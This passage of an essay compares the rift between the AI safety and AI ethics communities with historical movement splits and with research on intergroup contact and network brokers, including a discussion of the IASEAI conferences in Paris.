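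Stanton became president of the merged association and Anthony vice-president, but the state-by-state strategy prevailed. According to Daily Suffragist's *Mergers & Acquisitions*, the campaigners won only two of dozens of state referendums over the next two decades, in Colorado and Idaho, and the fight for a federal amendment lay dormant for more than twenty years. Matilda Joslyn Gage, a long-standing leader of the National association, regarded the merger as a hostile takeover. The merger may not be the only reason for the poor results, since the movement had been small and weak before it.

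Black women lost more, because the merged association courted white southerners and in 1903 its leaders accepted that state branches could set their own policies, which let southern branches exclude Black members. Such losses are easy to miss because the people who prevail often write the history. The historian Lisa Tetrault, in a book described in UNC Press' *The evolution of the creation story*, argues that, partly in response to the movement's internal disputes, Stanton, Anthony and their peers gradually created the familiar account in which the movement began at Seneca Falls in 1848.

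### The AFL and the CIO, 1935 to 1955

In the early 1930s the American Federation of Labor (AFL) consisted mainly of craft unions, which organised workers by skill. Industries such as steel, cars and rubber relied on semiskilled workers who did not belong to any craft. According to the National Employment Law Project, the mine workers' leader John L. Lewis argued that dividing a large industry among craft unions hurt solidarity and weakened workers in bargaining. In November 1935 he and leaders of other unions formed a committee inside the AFL to organise whole industries. The AFL suspended their unions the next year, and in 1938 those unions set up the independent Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO).

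President Roosevelt and some labour historians thought the split between the AFL and the CIO was unnecessary. EBSCO's *AFL and CIO Merge* also blames clashes of personality and generation. But the two sides had different members. AFL craft unions had often excluded Black workers, while the CIO recruited in factories that employed them. The CIO's Local 22, for example, was an interracial union of tobacco workers at R.J. Reynolds in North Carolina. The CIO also relied on left-wing organisers, some of them communists.

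Unions compete more directly than researchers do, because a worker normally pays dues to only one union. AFL and CIO unions raided each other's members, and some industries had both an AFL and a CIO union. Accounts differ on whether both federations suffered. NYU's *The Merger* describes membership as stalled in both by 1954, but Financial History (2025) reports that the AFL kept growing in white-collar, government and service work while the CIO stagnated. In June 1954, 105 of the 140 unions signed an agreement not to raid each other. The federations merged the next year, joining 10.6 million AFL members with 4.5 million from the CIO.

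By then the two sides had also become more alike. According to the encyclopedia article *AFL, CIO Merge*, most of the AFL had accepted organising by industry, and most of the CIO had become less tolerant of its left wing. The presidents of both federations died in 1952, and George Meany and Walter Reuther succeeded them. A few months later, Eisenhower took office as the first Republican president in twenty years. Fear of his labour policies gave the talks new impetus, according to Infoplease's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*. These changes came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered most.

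The CIO had already weakened its left wing before the talks began by expelling 11 unions over their communist ties in 1949 and 1950. These unions had nearly 650,000 members, though many rejoined through replacement unions, according to History Speak. One of the 11 was Local 22's parent union, so the purge also removed a notable example of Black and white workers organising together.

Tom Kerry, an American Trotskyist writing in 1955, rejected the idea that the AFL-CIO merger was a victory for the CIO. He argued that the CIO was the smaller side, had no prospect of catching up, and would enter the new federation as a subordinate department under craft-union leaders. Kerry's politics inclined him to be harsh, but the AFL's George Meany did become president of the combined federation.

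Rival movements can draw closer by dropping the members who make an alliance most difficult. AI safety and AI ethics could form a coalition that leaves out both the people who want to ban superintelligence and those who want to ban facial recognition.

### The 1990 letter to the environmental organisations

In March 1990 the Southwest Organizing Project, a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, sent a letter to the "Group of Ten", which included the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. About 100 clergy, academics, union organisers and activists signed it. Leaders of nine large organisations had held the group's first meeting in January 1981, the day after Ronald Reagan's inauguration, because they feared cuts to environmental protection (EBSCO, *The Group of Ten Meets for the First Time*).

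The signatories accused the environmental organisations of supporting a national monument on 13,000 acres the Acoma people considered ancestral land, and of opposing sheep grazing by a successful Chicano-run business. They listed corporate donors such as Exxon and Dow Chemical and said that groups accountable to polluters could not represent people harmed by pollution. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the others who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper made a similar complaint about academics who depend on Silicon Valley. The signatories gave the organisations 60 days to stop operating in communities of colour until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff. They also asked for a frank and open dialogue.

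The two sides differed sharply in makeup and methods. *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, a Los Angeles Times report from that April, described the professional staff of groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund as overwhelmingly well-educated white people who lobbied Congress and filed lawsuits. The community groups looked like the neighbourhoods they came from, and they used petitions, rallies and sit-ins.

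They also disagreed about what counted as an environmental issue. Richard Moore, who led the Albuquerque group, told High Country News that Earth Day organisers had dismissed groundwater contamination and uranium mining as irrelevant. He answered that the environment is "where we work, live and play". His side was expanding the meaning of "environment", much as Nelson and Lazar later tried to expand that of "safety". On the other side, a Sierra Club board member complained that the club's director was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization".

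That director, Michael Fischer, at first felt irritated and resentful. But he had already been trying to persuade his board to fund communities fighting toxic waste, and the letter strengthened his case. In 1991 he attended a summit of 650 environmental activists of colour, where a panel criticised him and the head of another organisation for three hours and gave them three minutes to reply. The following year he called for a "friendly takeover" of the club by people of colour, and the club hired its first environmental justice organiser.

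By 2010 the club had 12 such organisers and spent about $1 million a year on the programme, roughly 1 percent of its 2008 revenue. The other organisations gave High Country News their own accounts, which are probably flattering. The Natural Resources Defense Council had put environmental justice in its mission statement. The National Parks Conservation Association started a diversity programme in 1996 and closed it in 2003.

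Because no groups merged, the community groups kept their own leaders. The Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice records that they held a gathering of activists from their region three weeks after the letter. But they didn't get the relationship they had asked for. According to a reply in High Country News' *Letter of intent*, they had wanted the environmentalists to join a broader struggle for economic and social justice, and had never wanted a place on the environmentalists' agenda.

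Some conservationists think wilderness protection has lost out to urban concerns. Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar, objected that money the Sierra Club spends on cities is not available for wild land in Utah, and that "ecosystems come first". He was accusing people concerned with present harm to the poor of distracting from wilderness protection. In AI, people with that concern are usually the ones who accuse others of causing a distraction.

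### Disputes over how to describe the problem

In a 1993 study of the nuclear disarmament movement, Robert Benford examined disputes among groups that shared a goal but described it differently. He sorted the disputes by whether they concerned the cause of the problem, the remedy, or how to present their campaign so that the public would respond. The AI safety and AI ethics communities have all three kinds of dispute. They disagree about whether harm starts with the system or its owner, whether to pause training or regulate products, and whether talk of extinction wins support for regulation or helps AI companies.

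In the nuclear movement, newcomers wanted a moderate campaign limited to freezing the number of weapons. Older peace groups replied that the weapons were a symptom and a freeze would leave the causes of war in place. Ghaziani and Kretschmer quote Benford, who called such disputes "detrimental and facilitative". The disputes drained some groups of resources and stopped their campaigns, but spurred others on and helped activists find different ways to explain the cause. According to Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, they were worst among groups at the radical and moderate extremes, some of which fell apart.

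Movements can succeed despite internal quarrels. In June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, the coalition behind a demonstration in New York fought bitterly over whether to demand only a nuclear freeze or to include wider injustices, but turnout was still massive. In other cases, quarrels let outsiders shape the debate. Ghaziani and Kretschmer, drawing on research by Nancy Whittier, report that feminists disagreed so deeply about pornography in the 1980s and 1990s that their organisations stayed out of the main policy campaigns, and religious conservatives shaped the debate instead. If disagreement kept AI safety and AI ethics groups out of policy campaigns in the same way, AI companies would be the most likely to benefit.

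### How radicals can help moderates

In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines studied the funding that civil rights organisations received from foundations, churches, corporations, the government and other outside sources. He found that Black radicalism was followed by more funding for moderate groups, although many people believed that radicals had harmed the movement by frightening away white supporters. He called the help or harm that radicals do to moderates a "radical flank effect". *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) reviews Haines's later book on the subject.

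Kretschmer argues that Black Power groups frightened elites, who then became more willing to support the moderates. The radicals themselves don't necessarily benefit. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, for instance, lost much of its white support after taking up the slogan "Black Power" in 1966. The funding figures don't prove that radicals caused the increase, since donors were also reacting to riots, new civil rights laws and the murder of Martin Luther King.

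Later research makes the effect more credible. Kretschmer cites experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg in which a radical faction increased support for a moderate one, and a study of Texas in the 1970s. In Texas, moderate feminists presented themselves to conservative legislators as the alternative to radicals, and won support for a narrow bill that had previously met strong opposition. The study recommends this tactic only where legislators are hostile, because a united movement does better elsewhere.

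It is unclear who the radicals are in AI. A legislator might see a bias audit as modest next to a call to ban superintelligence, or a safety test as modest next to a call to ban facial recognition. The Ford Foundation's larger grants to AI ethics groups in 2023 fit the first possibility, but the foundation may also have been reacting to ChatGPT.

In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo (2007) found that more varied goals were associated with more protest, and more varied tactics with a better chance of winning the desired policy. If variety does have these effects, both sides could lose something by merging. The suffragists gave up some of their variety when they merged and let the federal campaign lapse.

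### Splits that never healed

Writers tend to compare the AI dispute with famous splits, some of which are famous because they ended in a merger. Studying only those cases shows how reconciliation happens but not how often. The environmental dispute is a partial exception, and other disputes ended with less reconciliation. In November 1994, representatives of 400 grassroots groups wrote to the fifteen largest environmental organisations to ask for a meeting. According to Community Rights US (1994), which published the letter, they received no substantive answer, only a brief, polite reply from the Sierra Club.

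Groups may stay apart even after the disagreement that divided them has ended. When the National Organization for Women decided to support abortion rights in its early years, a group of conservative Ohio members left and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. Within a few years the league supported abortion rights too, but it remained a separate organisation. Heaney and Rojas examine the split between two coalitions in the movement against the Iraq war, United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008).

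People also notice quarrels more when a movement is in trouble. Kretschmer cites a study of the British anti-nuclear movement, whose members had disagreed about policy and strategy from the beginning, but more visibly once the movement declined. Observers can mistake an old dispute like this for the cause of the decline. A fairer study would list the groups first and then follow all their disputes, however they ended. Gamson's 53 groups would be a good start, since he didn't choose them for how their quarrels ended.

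### Conditions that recur

| Condition | Suffragists, merged 1890 | AFL and CIO, merged 1955 | Environmental groups, not merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original dispute had faded | Yes, by 1870 | Mostly, by the early 1950s | No |
| New people led the talks | Yes, a founder's daughter | Yes, after both presidents died | No, though one existing director was sympathetic |
| Both sides feared the same government | Not clearly | Yes, Eisenhower's | Reagan's brought only the large organisations together |
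| Who gave up most | Supporters of a federal campaign, and Black women | The CIO and its left wing | Community groups that wanted a broader alliance |

Both mergers came after the original dispute had faded and new people had taken over. The suffragists took twenty more years to merge after their dispute faded, so that condition alone isn't enough. New people probably matter because they have fewer grievances to defend. AI safety has gained many new people, as most of its papers date from 2024 or later, but the best-known critics on each side in 2023 are still active, and the dispute over extinction hasn't faded.

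A common opponent does not always unite a movement. Deborah Balser compared four organisations, including the AFL and the 1960s student group Students for a Democratic Society, and found that outside pressure can turn a manageable disagreement into a schism. When the students lost opportunities to influence politics, one faction turned to violence and another argued that violence would lose them public support. In the Czech Republic, government harassment and lost funding after conservatives won the 1992 election helped split the environmental group Hnutí Duha.

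Kretschmer finds that splits are also common in boom times, because a breakaway group can easily find its own money and members and so has less reason to compromise. AI safety's fast-growing budgets therefore make a merger with AI ethics less likely. The two fields are more likely to follow the environmental groups, because those also began as separate organisations. In that case, some safety organisations will set up small programmes on present harms, and ethics researchers will complain that these are not the changes they asked for.

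## Whether shared goals and contact would reconcile the two communities

The American suffragists took 21 years to reunite, and the trade unions 20. Psychologists have tried to reconcile hostile groups within weeks, either by giving them a task they can only complete together or by getting their members to meet. Organisers of joint conferences on AI safety and AI ethics are trying much the same remedies.

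### The Robbers Cave experiment

In the summer of 1954 Muzafer Sherif, the psychologist behind realistic conflict theory, ran a boys' camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. His team recruited 22 boys aged about eleven and divided them into two matched groups. The boys were all white, Protestant and middle-class, and they didn't know each other, so differences in background could not explain any hostility that followed. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961), by Sherif and colleagues, describes the study in full.

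For about a week each group lived out of sight of the other. The boys hiked, cooked, swam and settled on leaders and nicknames. One group called itself the Rattlers and the other the Eagles. When the boys learned of the other group, they wanted to challenge it at baseball before the two had met.

The staff then held a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other events. Each winner would get a medal and a pocketknife, and the losers nothing. The two sides were soon trading insults. The Eagles lost a tug-of-war and burned the Rattlers' flag, and the groups raided each other's cabins. When the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers stole their prizes, and the staff had to separate the boys.

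In another contest, the boys collected beans scattered on the ground. The staff then projected a picture of what they said was each boy's haul and asked everyone to estimate the number of beans. The picture always showed 35, but the boys gave higher estimates for members of their own group.

In the last week the staff first tried simple contact. They had the groups eat and watch films together, but the boys threw food at each other. The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone. They blocked the camp's water supply, and all the boys searched for the fault. They said the camp couldn't afford to rent *Treasure Island*, and the groups pooled their money. When a truck that was supposed to fetch food appeared to stall, boys from both groups pulled it with the tug-of-war rope.

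The first shared task, restoring the water, didn't end the hostility, and the boys threw food again at supper afterward. Ending it took several tasks over several days. After the tournament, only 6 percent of the friends that Rattlers named were Eagles, and about 8 percent of the friends that Eagles named were Rattlers. By the end of the camp, the figures were 36 and 23 percent. Most of the boys wanted to go home on one bus, and the Rattlers spent $5 of prize money on drinks for everyone.

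In the Robbers Cave experiment, both groups of boys could see that the camp had no water, and they could look for the fault without first agreeing who deserved the prize knives. AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't agree that extinction is a danger, so preventing it can't be their shared goal. Slowing the race between AI developers is a better candidate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers that confront, bridge to or coexist with the other field, about 15 percent discuss the race, and these largely agree that competition undermines precautions. Neither community can slow the race alone. Some of their members already see this, as the two communities' joint campaigns over legislation show.

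Shared goals can also worsen relations when the joint effort fails. In a 1977 experiment by Stephen Worchel and colleagues, groups that had competed and then failed at a joint task liked each other less afterwards. Members of a coalition that loses its first bill might blame each other, though two of the three sponsors of California's vetoed SB 1047 worked together again the next year.

### What Gina Perry found in the archives

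The psychologist Gina Perry went through Sherif's papers and tracked down some of the boys for *The Lost Boys* (2018). She describes an earlier camp at Middle Grove, New York, in 1953, which Sherif abandoned and never fully reported. Sherif let the boys make friends before dividing them into two teams. The staff then stole clothes and wrecked a tent so that each team would blame the other, but the boys began to suspect the staff and stayed friendly.

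In Oklahoma, Sherif kept the groups apart from the start. Perry argues that Sherif's staff also encouraged the raids, and that Sherif had decided what the experiment would show before it began. Nobody had told the boys they were in an experiment, and some first learned of it from Perry decades later.

In 1976 the psychologist Michael Billig pointed out that the staff of the Robbers Cave summer camp were a third group, because they set the contest between the two groups of boys, chose the prizes and cut off the water. Governments and large donors have a similar role in the AI dispute. A minister who invites only one expert on "AI risk" creates a contest, and a funder that accepts only joint applications creates a shared task.

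Perry's evidence weakens the claim that a contest is enough to make any two groups hostile. It does less to weaken the claim that shared tasks reduce hostility, but that claim rests on a single pair of groups with no comparison group, so the boys might have calmed down after the tournament without any shared tasks.

The failure at Middle Grove suggests that friendships made before people take sides can keep them from quarrelling. Tajfel and Turner drew the opposite lesson from Sherif's camps, that dividing friends into teams easily ends their friendship. If Middle Grove is the better guide, the best time to bring AI researchers together is the start of a doctorate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint doctoral programmes, and Roytburg and Miller suggest doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

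### The evidence on contact

The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the best-known theory of contact in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He thought merely meeting people from another group could confirm a prejudice as easily as weaken it. Contact should reduce prejudice when the two groups have equal status in the situation, want the same thing, have to cooperate to get it, and have the support of law, custom or the people in charge.

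In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies, with about 250,000 participants, to test whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was –0.21, so people with more contact tended to be slightly less prejudiced. At that size, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average contact would have below-average prejudice, compared with 43 of every 100 with less contact. The correlation was stronger in studies that met Allport's conditions, at about –0.29, compared with about –0.20 in the others. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not essential.

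Most of these studies did not assign people to contact at random. Tolerant people are more likely to make friends in another group, which would produce the same correlation even if contact did nothing. In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green found only 27 studies that assigned people at random and measured the result at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations, enough to make an average person less prejudiced than about 65 percent of people who had no contact.

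Paluck and colleagues agreed that contact typically reduces prejudice, but found much weaker effects on racial and ethnic prejudice than on other kinds. They found no suitable study of racial prejudice among adults over 25. They also found too little research on Allport's conditions to say which matter, and thought contact theory was not yet ready to guide policy.

Contact can improve relations within a shared activity without clearly improving them elsewhere. In a study published in 2020, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers in northern Iraq, whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslims. Players on mixed teams were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority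 Mosul or to attend a mixed social event.

Contact may also work less well on groups that differ in their opinions. Someone who works with a disabled colleague may learn that her assumptions about disabled people were false, but an ethics researcher who finds that a safety researcher is kind and well read has learned nothing about whether AI could cause human extinction. Erik Santoro and David Broockman (2022) paired American Democrats with Republicans for video calls. People who talked about their idea of a perfect day felt much warmer towards the other party afterwards, though this had almost disappeared three months later. Calls about the parties' disagreements hardly helped. Most conversations at a conference on AI risk are also about points of disagreement, though people socialize there too.

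### Why people resist merging

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed a different remedy, called common ingroup identity. They reasoned that because people favour their own group, two groups that come to think of themselves as one should favour each other. In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner and colleagues had students solve a problem in groups of three and then brought pairs of groups together. They seated the members of some pairs alternately around one table and asked them to choose a single name. These students rated the people from the other trio more highly than did students whose trios stayed separate. Students treated as six individuals were also less biased, but mainly because they rated their former teammates lower.

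Merging real groups is harder, because members value what makes their group distinct. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg (2000) studied humanities students and mathematics and science students at an Australian university. Bias was strongest among students encouraged to think of themselves only as members of the university, and weakest among those reminded of both the university and their own faculty. This result favours what psychologists call a dual identity, in which people belong to a larger group without giving up the smaller one.

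Members of a merged group also disagree about what its typical member is like. In *Of Bikers, Teachers and Germans* (2004), Sven Waldzus and colleagues found that sports-bike riders and chopper riders each rated their own kind as more typical of bikers than the other kind rated it. The larger or richer group usually has more power to make its view the official one. The smaller group then has to choose between changing and being an atypical member, even though it was promised full membership.

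AI ethics researchers have good reason to expect a merger to sideline their work if the merged field is funded mainly by today's large AI donors, who give far more to safety than to ethics. Some on the safety side have the same fear. Yudkowsky thought that broadening the word "safety" would bury the work on extinction, and safety researchers might well be the minority in a merged university department.

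### When harmony weakens a group's demands

Joint meetings could also make people friendlier and still leave the weaker community worse off. Tamar Saguy, Nicole Tausch, John Dovidio and Felicia Pratto tested this in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). They divided students into two groups and let one group decide how to share out extra course credits. Members of the two groups first talked either about what they had in common or about how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, the weaker group expected a fairer share. The stronger group liked the weaker group more but didn't give it more credits.

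Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends were more likely to think that Jews were fair, and people who thought so were less supportive of changes to reduce inequality. The survey can't show which came first. A much larger study by Tabea Hässler and colleagues (2020), with nearly 13,000 people in 69 countries, found a similar pattern. People with more contact generally supported social change less if they belonged to a disadvantaged group, and more if they belonged to an advantaged one.

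The second half of that result is good news for ethics researchers. A safety researcher with friends in AI ethics might argue inside her own community for money or places on an agenda that ethicists could not win for themselves. The director of the Sierra Club did something similar after the 1990 letter. Julia Becker and colleagues (2013) found that contact with a member of a stronger group did not make members of a weaker group less willing to act against inequality if that person openly called it unfair. This evidence suggests that safety researchers who want an alliance should say publicly, if they believe it, that a government should not have dropped bias from an institute's remit.

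It isn't always clear which group is weaker. Safety researchers have more philanthropic money and closer ties to the companies, while ethics researchers have had more secure places in universities. Safety researchers, too, could lose from harmony. For example, they might stop talking about extinction at joint meetings because it makes their hosts uncomfortable, and officials might then conclude that the danger had receded.

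### The conferences in Paris

The largest attempt to bring the two communities together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, the association grew out of the British government's 2023 summit. A steering committee led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, began work in May 2024, and the association became a legal non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members.

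The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The participants included Max Tegmark and Kate Crawford, who in 2016 had called superintelligence a distraction. CDAC Network reports "thousands of participants", but that is hard to reconcile with Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, which describes a free, invitation-only event that required a statement of interest or an abstract. CDAC Network's figure may include people who watched online. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. None of these accounts gives the number of participants from each community.

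These meetings only partly satisfy Allport's conditions. The association's Council gives the two sides something like equal status, since its Community Committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that often works on AI ethics. But Russell is the association's president, and some of its money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million in general support, and a page with the same title (2026) lists another of $1.95 million. Mitchell sits on a committee of a body partly funded by the organisation whose pause letter she attacked in 2023. Perhaps the quarrel has softened, or perhaps she judges each project on its merits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask how to design "funding-neutral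 spaces" for such work. That would be easier if foundations associated with AI ethics gave similar sums.

Participants seem to share some goals. *IASEAI '25* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that many speakers at the conference thought AI was advancing faster than the rules meant to govern it. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action that asked for binding safety standards, international cooperation and more public money for research. According to Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*, the 2026 meeting stressed international "red lines", meaning things that no developer may do. Both communities can support red lines in general, but they may disagree when they have to choose between red lines on superintelligence and on facial recognition.

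The conferences meet the condition of cooperation least clearly. Roytburg and Miller note that IASEAI's call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a 2026 panel on human values with speakers on human rights, democratic values and AI governance. The panel may have been useful to them, but a panel like this doesn't require anyone to work with a safety engineer. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, it would be coexistence rather than bridging.

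Other sessions were closer to Sherif's shared tasks. *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes a workshop on how people can effectively oversee AI systems, which DFKI researchers organised with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford. They also presented GRACE, a design that restricts what an AI agent may do, using an AI therapy assistant as their example. One component learns from a human which actions are morally acceptable in which circumstances, a second chooses the most effective action within those limits, and a third checks that the agent complies. Neither field could complete such a design well alone, because containing an agent is a typical safety problem and deciding what a therapist may do is a typical ethics problem.

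The conferences also have some support from authority, since intergovernmental bodies hosted them and established institutes, including the Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford, have joined. But a young researcher's career depends more on her supervisor and hiring committees, who may give her little credit for a paper that belongs to neither field.

There is little evidence that these meetings have changed participants' views. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that speakers as different as Hinton and Mitchell shared a "sense of existential urgency" in 2025. But a consultant's impression of the mood doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and Mitchell may have thought different things were urgent. The experts in *Studying People to Study AI* gave similar risk ratings, but they came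 mainly through IASEAI and may have agreed before they joined. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of participants' attitudes before and after any of these meetings.

### What the meetings should change

The four explanations of the divide lead to different expectations of joint meetings:

| Explanation | What joint meetings should achieve | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
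| Boundary work | Politeness at the meeting, and renewed attacks when a government chooses its advisers | Participants also stop attacking each other's expertise in testimony and in the press |
| Competition | Little, unless the meetings bring grants or posts that the two sides must share | Hostility falls although the two sides still compete for the same grants |
| Group identity | Warmer feelings, especially between people who become friends, but resentment of any merger | People who make friends across the divide stay as hostile as before |
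| Real disagreement | A more accurate idea of what the other side thinks, with little change in views on extinction or on publishing model weights | Participants change their policy views without learning any new facts or arguments |

Roytburg and Miller's proposals would test some of these expectations. They want tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and review panels drawn from both fields. They also want shared tests of AI systems, which might, for example, require a model both to resist jailbreaking and to treat different groups of people fairly. Competition theorists would expect a joint track to help if it offered publications that neither side could get alone. Identity theorists would expect it to help only if the writers could remain "safety" or "ethics" researchers. If the quarrel comes from real disagreement, a joint paper should be easy to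 write on testing but hard to write on whether to halt AI development.

Organisers could test whether meetings help reconcile the two communities. If a workshop has more suitable applicants than places, they could choose participants at random and survey both those who got in and those who didn't, before the workshop and six months later. They would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, and nearly 400 in each if the true effect were only 0.2. One workshop is too small for this, but several conferences could pool their results.

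The survey should ask participants separately how they feel about the people they met and about the other community as a whole, because Mousa's players improved much more on the first than on the second. It should also ask them to estimate what the other community believes, such as what share of safety researchers are longtermists. Their answers should then be compared with a survey of that community.

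Feelings matter less if people go back to working as before, so researchers should also track what participants publish. As a baseline, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations at twelve other conferences up to 2025 were inside one community. They also found that 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other through shared papers, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. Papers take a year or more to write and publish, so neither Paris conference could have affected these figures much. A later count should include IASEAI's own papers and exclude people who already worked across the divide before attending.

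To test the harmony objection, the same survey would have to record what participants want from regulators. Before the workshop and again six months later, ethics researchers could say how strongly they want regulators to cover discrimination, and safety researchers how strongly they want them to cover loss of control. If both groups like each other more but one has stopped pressing its demand, the organisers should check whether its members were persuaded by a good argument or only became reluctant to upset the other group.

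## Researchers who connect the two communities

Some researchers worked with people in both AI safety and AI ethics before anyone organised a conference to bring the two groups together. Sociologists call people who connect groups in this way brokers. They have mostly studied brokers in companies, where it is easy to see who talks to whom and who gets promoted. Some found that brokers do unusually well, while others found that they get stuck between groups that each expect their loyalty.

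### What brokers gain

In 1992 the sociologist Ronald Burt used the term "structural hole" for a gap between groups that have few direct ties. People in the same group mostly hear the same things, so ten contacts who all know each other bring little more news than one would. *The Diversity Bandwidth Trade off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) quotes Burt's description of a large, diverse network as "the best guarantee of having a contact present where useful information is aired". Burt adds that people who hear news early have an advantage even when it eventually reaches everyone.

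In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) compares two imaginary people who have seven contacts each. James's contacts all belong to one close group. Robert's come from three groups and don't know one another, so he can tell each group things it hasn't heard. An AI safety researcher who meets the same seven colleagues at every workshop is in James's position, and one who also knows people at FAccT and in a law faculty is closer to Robert's.

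Burt tested the idea on 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked them whom they discussed their work with and how they would improve the supply chain, and 455 offered an idea. Two senior managers then scored the ideas from 1 to 5 without seeing whose they were. Ideas from the managers with the most open networks averaged 2.4, and both judges dismissed 14 percent of those ideas. Ideas from the managers with the most closed networks averaged 1.5, and both judges dismissed 43 percent. Once Burt took networks into account, a manager's rank, age and education made no clear difference to the score.

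He thinks brokers can help in four ways. They can explain each group's difficulties to the other, bring a useful practice from one group to the other, notice when two problems are alike, or combine ideas from both groups into something new. Roytburg and Miller suggest practices that the two AI communities could share. Ethics researchers could audit biased systems with the interpretability tools that safety researchers developed, and safety researchers could use participatory methods to find out which human values a system should serve.

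*Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, a 2026 paper, argues that Burt's measure of how closed a network is mainly reflects how many contacts a person has and how evenly they divide their attention among them, and doesn't capture whether those contacts belong to separate groups. If so, Burt may have found only that managers who know more people have better ideas. A safety researcher with twenty co-authors in her own field might then have ideas as good as those of one with ten in safety and ten in ethics.

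The company also differed from AI research in that its bosses had authority over every group and could reward anyone who helped the groups work together. No one has that authority over both AI safety and AI ethics. A computer science department and the reviewers at FAccT each judge a paper by their own standards, and Burt says an idea is only as valuable as its audience thinks it is. Rewards for connecting the two communities are therefore more likely to come from outsiders who want both kinds of advice, such as ministers and foundations.

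Rewarding brokers didn't close the gaps even in the company Burt studied. Ten months after his survey, Burt asked the new head of the supply chain about 100 of the most promising ideas and found that only 16 of the managers who proposed them had tried to win support. Most managers had discussed their ideas with colleagues they were already close to.

### Five positions a broker can hold

Brokers differ in whether they belong to either of the groups they connect. Gould and Fernandez (1989) showed that once people are divided into groups, there are exactly five possibilities. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Brokerage*, illustrates them with diagrams. The AI examples here are invented:

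| Role | What the broker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Connects two members of her own community | A safety researcher introduces two others |
| Gatekeeper | Brings information from outside into her own community | A safety researcher tells colleagues which FAccT papers to read |
| Representative | Takes information from her own community to outsiders | An ethics researcher explains bias audits at a safety workshop |
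| Consultant | Connects two members of a community she doesn't belong to | A lawyer introduces two ethics researchers |
| Liaison | Connects two communities and belongs to neither | A foundation officer pairs a safety engineer with an ethicist |

A broker's strengths depend on their position relative to the two communities. The William T. Grant Foundation, which has considered how research reaches practitioners, thinks gatekeepers are best placed to filter information because they already speak their colleagues' language, while liaisons are best placed to combine two kinds of expertise. The speaker on FAR.AI's website who told safety researchers that ethicists understand governance was acting as a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers can influence their own community without winning over the other one, so they probably face the least suspicion.

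### What brokers risk

*When Brokerage Between Friendship Cliques Endangers Trust* (Tasselli and Kilduff, 2018) summarises the sociologist David Krackhardt's 1999 account of a less comfortable kind of brokerage. In a clique, every member has a strong, mutual tie to every other, and someone who is the only link between two cliques has to satisfy both. In Krackhardt's case study, an employee with friends in several cliques was "frozen by the set of constraints imposed by the numerous cliques".

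Friends expect candour, but they also expect people to keep their secrets and take their side. Someone with two separate sets of friends can't easily do all of this for both. Burt's Robert avoids this problem because his contacts don't know each other and so can't discuss him. People at the same AI ethics institute or safety non-profit usually know each other, so Krackhardt's account better fits someone with friends at both kinds of organisation.

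But Burt (2015) found that bankers and supply-chain managers who connected close-knit groups still did better at work than those who didn't. Tasselli and Kilduff think personality explains some of the difference. In two samples of employees, friends trusted a person who connected separate cliques if that person adjusted easily to different company and didn't blurt things out. People in the same position without these skills were less trusted in both groups, according to a summary by the Rotterdam School of Management (2017).

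Researchers can use this kind of tact only up to a point, because both communities can read their papers and see which open letters they signed. A researcher who writes about whether to halt AI development can't keep their opinion of one community from the other, the way a manager can with two groups of friends.

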